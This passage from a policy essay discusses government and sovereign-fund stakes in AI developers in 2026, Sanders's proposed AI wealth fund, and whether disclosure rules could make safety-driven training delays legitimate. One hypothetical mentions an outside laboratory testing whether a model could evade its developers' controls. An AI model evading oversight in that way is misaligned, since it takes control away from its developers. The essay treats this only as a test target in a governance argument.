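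A stock market listing makes more of this public. In the United States, a listed company has to publish its shareholders' voting rights, the items they vote on and the results. It also has to name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares, which would reveal a large state holding but not a small one.

That extra information can come with very little power, as it does at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The newsletter Universal Asset Owners reported in August 2026 that NBIM owns 0.05% of SpaceX's equity but has 0.01% of the votes. This gap is extreme, but the newsletter calculates that NBIM has US$188 billion, or 11.3% of its shares by value, in companies where its voting rights are smaller than its ownership. Because SpaceX is listed, Norwegians can look up the fund's stake and should be able to read its votes before each meeting, but those votes are very unlikely to change a result.

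A company's stock market listing doesn't require its state investors to match that openness. If GIC and NBIM own shares in the same listed AI developer, both can vote on its directors, but only NBIM publishes each vote and its reasons for opposing the board.

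## Could disclosure make AI safety decisions taken through ownership legitimate?

State investors own small stakes in several AI developers, but their published votes reveal almost nothing about safety. In 2026, American politicians began discussing much larger public stakes, up to half of each company. A government with a stake that large could use its rights as a shareholder to influence how a developer handles safety. For example, it might delay the training of a new model without passing a law or holding a hearing. Publishing such a decision would help people judge it, but state investors' usual disclosures focus on votes, and a large shareholder can often get its way without voting.

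### The proposals of 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump told reporters that he was interested in small government stakes in the biggest AI companies. He described this as almost "a partnership with the American public" that would make people rich, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). His advisers disagreed about who would get the money. Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Neither plan, as reported, covers who would vote the shares.

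About four weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. The stake would be worth about US$42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. No other developer had indicated that it would. The government got its Intel shares under an existing law, but a deal with the AI developers would probably need a new one, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

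Of the three plans, only Senator Bernie Sanders's has a published legal text, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Any company that earned more than US$200 million a year from AI would have to issue new shares until the government owned half of it. The transfer would cover every class of share in proportion, so a founder who held 60% of the votes through special shares would be left with 30%. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the government's votes. The president would appoint its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, subject to Senate confirmation.

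| | Trump's remarks | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | Small, no figure set | 5% of each leading developer | 50% of each large AI company |
| Voting rights | No terms published | No terms published | The commission casts all votes and names directors |
| Safety | No terms published | No terms published | "Public safety" is one of five goals |
| Disclosure | No terms published | No terms published | Votes published at least quarterly, without reasons |

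The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (28 August 2026) found that the White House had released no details of its plans as of July. The report also warned that companies or their shareholders might challenge Sanders's bill as unconstitutional. The bill was still in committee in mid-August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

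Sanders wants to use the shares for more than dividends. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his Senate office, quotes him as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". But the bill is vaguer about safety than its publicity. The summary published with the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* says that a commissioner will have expertise in AI safety, while the bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. A former product manager at one of the companies could meet that requirement two years after leaving.

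### A 5% owner asks for a delay

Suppose a public fund owns 5% of a listed AI developer. In January, the company says it will start training its next model on 1 March. An outside laboratory is still testing whether the current model could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade its developers' controls. The laboratory won't finish until the end of April, and the fund wants the company to wait for the results before it starts training.

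The fund can't order this. Training schedules are a matter for the board and its managers, and nothing about them will be on the ballot at the annual meeting in mid-June. So the fund's staff meet the company's chair in February and ask for a two-month delay. If the fund publishes only a voting record, citizens will see one of these results:

| What happened in private | The fund's vote in June | Published reason |
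|---|---|---|
| The fund never asked | For all directors | None |
| The company agreed to wait | For all directors | None |
| The company refused, and the fund accepted its argument | For all directors | None |
| The company refused, and the fund objected | Against the director responsible for safety | A standard sentence about risk oversight |

A reader can't tell the first three cases apart. In the fourth, the vote comes more than three months after training began and probably changes nothing, since the director wins with 85.5% if 90% of the other shares support her. At OpenAI, even that protest vote might be impossible because, according to Forkast's *The 5% Gambit*, the company's non-profit foundation appoints and removes all the directors.

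An ownership policy would help more if it were specific. If it only called for "human oversight and control", as NBIM's expectations do, the fund could claim to have followed it whatever it did in February. The fund could instead announce in advance that it will ask any developer to postpone training a more capable model while an outside test of the current one is unfinished. Citizens could then argue about the rule before it affected anyone, and the company could plan for it. But they would not learn from the policy that this company had an unfinished test, or whether the fund had asked it to wait.

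A reasoned decision modelled on those of Norway's Council on Ethics would tell citizens much more. An independent body would investigate, send the company a draft and then publish a document containing:

1. **The facts:** which model the laboratory is testing, for what kind of danger, and when it expects to finish.
2. **The standard:** the published rule about unfinished tests.
3. **The connection:** why an unfinished test of one model is a reason not to start training another.
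4. **The company's reply:** what it said about the draft, including what the delay would cost.
5. **The decision:** what the fund is asking for, when the request expires and what the fund will do if the company refuses.

Most of the argument would be about the connection. The company could say that the danger comes from releasing a model, not training it, so the test and the training can happen at the same time. The fund might answer that a dangerous model can be stolen, or misused inside the company, before anyone releases it. A critic might accept that answer and still think two months is too long, or object that the company's rivals won't wait. A voting record doesn't include the reasoning this critic would need to dispute the decision.

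The Council's procedure would need to be faster, though. It was designed for exclusions, which could take many months, while this fund has a few weeks before training begins. The company might have to answer the draft in ten days, which leaves less time to correct mistakes. A fund could save time by having the independent body assess the developer's testing every year, before any dispute.

The fund's legal purpose also limits the reasons it can give. Suppose the delay would cost the company US$2 billion in value, of which the fund would bear US$100 million. A fund that must seek good returns can justify the request only if it expects the test to save the company more than US$2 billion, perhaps by cutting the chance of a US$400 billion loss by more than half a percentage point. Harm to people who own no shares counts only if it leads to lawsuits, new rules or lost customers. The fund could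 therefore publish honest reasons that leave out the harm most citizens care about, because its mandate doesn't allow it to act on that harm.

### When a phone call is enough

Now suppose the fund owns 60% of the same developer. In February, the fund's head phones the company's chair and says the fund would be more comfortable if training waited until May. The chair knows the fund can replace the board, and the company soon announces a delay for "operational reasons". In June, the fund votes for every director.

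The voting record now looks as it would if the fund had never called. A 5% owner whose request fails may at least vote against a director, which the record would show. A controlling owner's request seldom fails, so the record is least informative about the owner with the most power. An ownership policy could help by requiring the fund to make such requests in writing or put them to a shareholder meeting, but it wouldn't reveal a call that broke this rule. A reasoned decision would be as useful as before only if the law treated the call as a decision. Otherwise the fund could say it had merely shared a view and had nothing to publish.

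The other shareholders also have a stronger claim to an explanation here, because they own 40% of the company and bear 40% of the cost of a delay they could not stop.

Under Sanders's bill, the commission would place representatives on each company's board, and those directors could vote directly to delay training. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), Sanders writes of "equal representation" on boards, but the bill gives the commission only as many seats as its shares entitle it to fill. With exactly half of the shares, the commission could block any ordinary resolution. If a fifth of the other shares went unvoted, it would have about 56% of the votes cast and could also pass one.

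The bill's disclosure rules would miss most of this. The commission must publish its shareholder votes, so Americans could see whom it had put on the board. Those directors' actions would belong in an annual report, but the bill requires that report to cover "each commissioner serving on the board" and elsewhere disqualifies anyone on such a board from being a commissioner. Read literally, the report would cover nobody, presumably because of a drafting mistake that the Senate could easily fix. Even then, the report could leave out any "material nonpublic information of the company", which would probably include a secret delay to a training run.

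A government can also get this kind of influence through a small stake that comes with special rights, such as the US government's golden share in U.S. Steel. The Chinese government's investments in AI companies often carry decision-making rights, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A government may not need shares to influence an AI company's safety decisions. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick then phoned Altman and warned against going ahead without approval from more agencies, according to a report by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires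 US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*. OpenAI complied, and released the model generally on 9 July after what Altman called a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

The public learned of all this from a staff memo, an unnamed source and a television interview. The government owned no part of OpenAI at the time, so a voting record or ownership policy would have had nothing to cover. If it had owned 5%, outsiders could not have been sure whether Lutnick was calling as a regulator or as a shareholder, and he could have chosen whichever role required less disclosure. A duty to publish should therefore apply to the request itself, before anyone votes and whichever role the official is acting in.

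### Dangerous findings and share prices

Some safety findings shouldn't be public. If the laboratory finds that the model gives useful help with a pathogen, publishing its questions and the model's answers would help people who want to cause harm. Citizens can judge a delay without those details, but they need to know what kind of danger the laboratory was testing for, who did the testing, how serious a result would justify waiting and when the delay will end.

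The US government withheld more than that in another case in June. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details, according to a source quoted by Axios and cited in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. The same source said the company had completed the government's tests and had approval to release Fable. Export controls followed, and the models were unavailable for most of June. A company that doesn't know what the threat is can't fix or contest it, so this secrecy is much harder to defend than keeping a test's methods private, even if officials had a good reason for acting so fast.

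Delays can also move share prices. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially to list on the stock market. Investors in a listed developer would want to know if its next model will be two months late. A fund could cause a disorderly fall in the price if it announced the delay before the company did, but it would have to avoid trading if it knew and said nothing. The simplest solution is for the fund and the company to announce the delay at the same time.

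If they can't, the information becomes harmless to publish fairly quickly. In the example, the delay is no longer news once training starts in May, and the fund could then publish its full reasons. Sanders's bill exempts inside information from publication but doesn't require the commission to publish it later. That omission matters more than the exemption, which most listed companies would insist on.

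A fund could also publish on time but give no useful information, as NBIM often does with its standard paragraphs. NBIM's practice is partly excusable because it votes on so many proposals. A fund might ask for only a handful of training delays a year, so it could explain each one properly. The law could require it to state the danger, the evidence, the company's answer and the result that would end the delay. The fund could still meet all four requirements with empty phrases, so somebody would need the power to reject inadequate disclosures.

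### An owner that also regulates, and foreign owners

A stake would give the government a financial interest in its own safety decisions. Axios pointed this out about OpenAI's offer, under which the government would partly own a company while deciding whether to limit its releases. Sanders's office estimates that his fund would be worth US$7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or US$350 billion. If safety delays reduced the companies' value by 10% for a year, the payout would fall by US$35 billion, or about US$100 per American. A commission that asked for a delay might have to justify the smaller payments to voters.

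A financial interest doesn't always favour speed. An owner also loses money if a model causes a disaster, and a fund that owns half of every developer has less reason than a single company to rush ahead of the others. But dividends arrive every year and a disaster may never come, so politicians will probably feel pressure for growth more often than pressure for caution.

Altman's plan to include every leading developer would reduce the danger that the government favours the one company it owns, but the government could still favour the whole industry over people who might be harmed by it. Publishing the value of the stake beside each regulatory decision would let people spot a possible conflict of interest but wouldn't remove it. To remove the conflict, the government would have to give ownership and regulation to separate bodies, as the OECD recommends, and stop ministers from directing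 both.

A fund that owns several competing developers faces another problem with safety decisions. If it asks only one company to wait, rivals get ahead and the delay may achieve little. If it asks all of them, it is coordinating competitors, a danger that American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* raises about government directors on rival boards. Sanders's bill forbids the commission from voting in any way that coordinates how companies compete with each other, which protects customers but could also rule out a joint pause for testing. A regulator could openly impose the same pause on every developer, including those in which the state owns nothing, and this is one of the best arguments for regulation instead of ownership.

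A foreign fund would also risk objections from the developer's government. If the Norwegian fund publicly asked an American developer to delay a training run, the US State Department would probably object more strongly than it did to the Caterpillar sale, because a foreign state would be trying to slow down a strategic industry. NBIM, which already makes an exception to its policies for US rules on corporate control, might reasonably decide to ask in private or not at all.

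Publishing a general rule beforehand would make such a request look less hostile, particularly if the fund applied the rule to developers in every country. That might not be enough for a government that sees AI as a race, but a secret request could cause more anger if it leaked, because the fund would have to explain both the request and the secrecy. Norway's suspension of exclusions suggests that a fund's own government may give way before any foreign government retaliates, so the fund needs rules that are hard to suspend quickly.

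### Four possible remedies

Each of these remedies has a working precedent, though two of the precedents come from outside share ownership.

| Remedy | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the fact-finding from the decision | Norway's Council on Ethics and Norges Bank, 2015–2025 | The government can suspend it |
| Log contacts with the company | The US Federal Communications Commission's rules on private lobbying | Officials may leave a call out |
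| Publish after a delay | Norway's exclusions, announced after the sale | People can't object in time |
| Give a parliamentary committee a confidential annex | Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | Members can't tell voters what they read |

Because Norway separated the Council's fact-finding from the bank's decision, outsiders could compare the bank's reasons with the Council's findings. For AI, a public testing institute or an outside laboratory could report on the model, and the fund would then decide whether to ask for a delay. Outsiders could make the same comparison only if both the report and the fund's reasons were public. In the Anthropic case, if the source was right, government testers had cleared Fable and other officials then ordered the company to withdraw it. Without the test report or the reasons for the order, the public couldn't tell which of them had made the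 mistake.

Disclosure rules could require both the state fund and the AI developer to record every conversation they have about training, testing or release. To hide a call, both would have to falsify their records, and an auditor could compare the two. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telecoms, has a similar rule for lobbying. Companies can lobby its officials privately about most proposed rules, but must then file a summary of the conversation in the public record. Publishing the fund's and developer's records would go further than the OECD, which recommends only that governments keep such records.

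In June, a log entry saying that the commerce secretary had phoned OpenAI about the release of GPT-5.6 would have given Congress something to ask about, even without any details of the model. But keeping a log might make officials more formal and less frank, or push their conversations onto private phones. South Korea's experience suggests that only an investigator who can seize documents will find those conversations.

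Norway delayed publication only until its fund had sold the shares. The US Federal Reserve waits about five years to release full transcripts of its meetings on interest rates. That would be too long for AI, where a model may be obsolete within a year. For a postponed training run, a state fund could publish its reasons when training starts or after 90 days, whichever comes first. The date has to be fixed in advance, because an agency that can decide when a matter is no longer sensitive will usually wait.

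Some material will always be too dangerous to publish and could go in a confidential annex. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, sees secret material from the intelligence agencies and publishes reports with the sensitive passages removed. A committee could examine the evidence for a training delay in the same way. The closest American precedent for shareholdings is the oversight Congress set up for the 2008 rescue programme. Roytburg found nothing like it for today's government stakes.

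The committee would need to be able to say publicly that it was dissatisfied, even if it couldn't say why. It would also need staff who understand the tests, since a member of parliament reading 80 pages of evaluation results without help is unlikely to spot a weak test. The transparency clause in Sanders's bill provides only for public disclosures, so findings too sensitive to publish would not have to go to Congress either.

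The log is the most urgent of the four for a controlling stake, because the other three depend on someone knowing that a decision exists. For a 5% stake, separate fact-finding would probably add more, since the fund's influence depends largely on whether the company and other investors believe what it says.

### What publication can't supply

Daniels and Sabin's first condition is that the public can see a decision and the reasons for it. Disclosure can meet this condition if investors must disclose their private requests as well as their votes. It can also help with the second condition, relevance, because people need to read the reasons to check whether they rest on good evidence. The public cannot fully check reasons that depend on secret test results, so someone independent has to check those results on its behalf.

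Meeting their condition on challenges requires an appeal process. In the example, the developer should be able to ask a separate body to shorten or cancel the delay, and that body would have to answer within days, since an appeal that takes two months is useless against a two-month delay. People who think the fund was wrong not to ask for a delay also need a way to complain. They can't be parties to every case, but a public advocate could bring one for them. Sanders's bill makes safety decisions easier to take but also harder to contest, because it protects directors named by the commission, and board actions that follow its goals, from any legal challenge on the ground that they advanced those goals, even at the other shareholders' expense.

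Publishing records doesn't punish a fund head who leaves a call out of the log or a minister who goes around the fund, so enforcement also needs a sanction. Under Sanders's bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This would protect the commission from a president who wanted a friend's company left alone, which is an advantage after what happened in South Korea. But a commissioner who made a careless decision in good faith would probably keep the job until the five-year term ended. The law could give a court or an inspector general narrower powers, such as fining officials for unrecorded contacts or cancelling a request that the fund hadn't explained.

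The authority to use shares for safety has to come from a legislature. A 5% owner can ask for a delay as any shareholder can, provided its mandate allows it to spend public money on safety. A controlling owner that orders a delay is in effect making a rule for the company, and a law should explicitly authorize it to do so. Sanders's bill would supply only a very loose mandate, because it lists public safety alongside worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency without ranking them. The commission could cite public safety to delay a training run or financial solvency to let it go ahead. Congress could narrow the mandate by stating which tests justify a delay, how long a delay may last and when the commission must leave the matter to a regulator.
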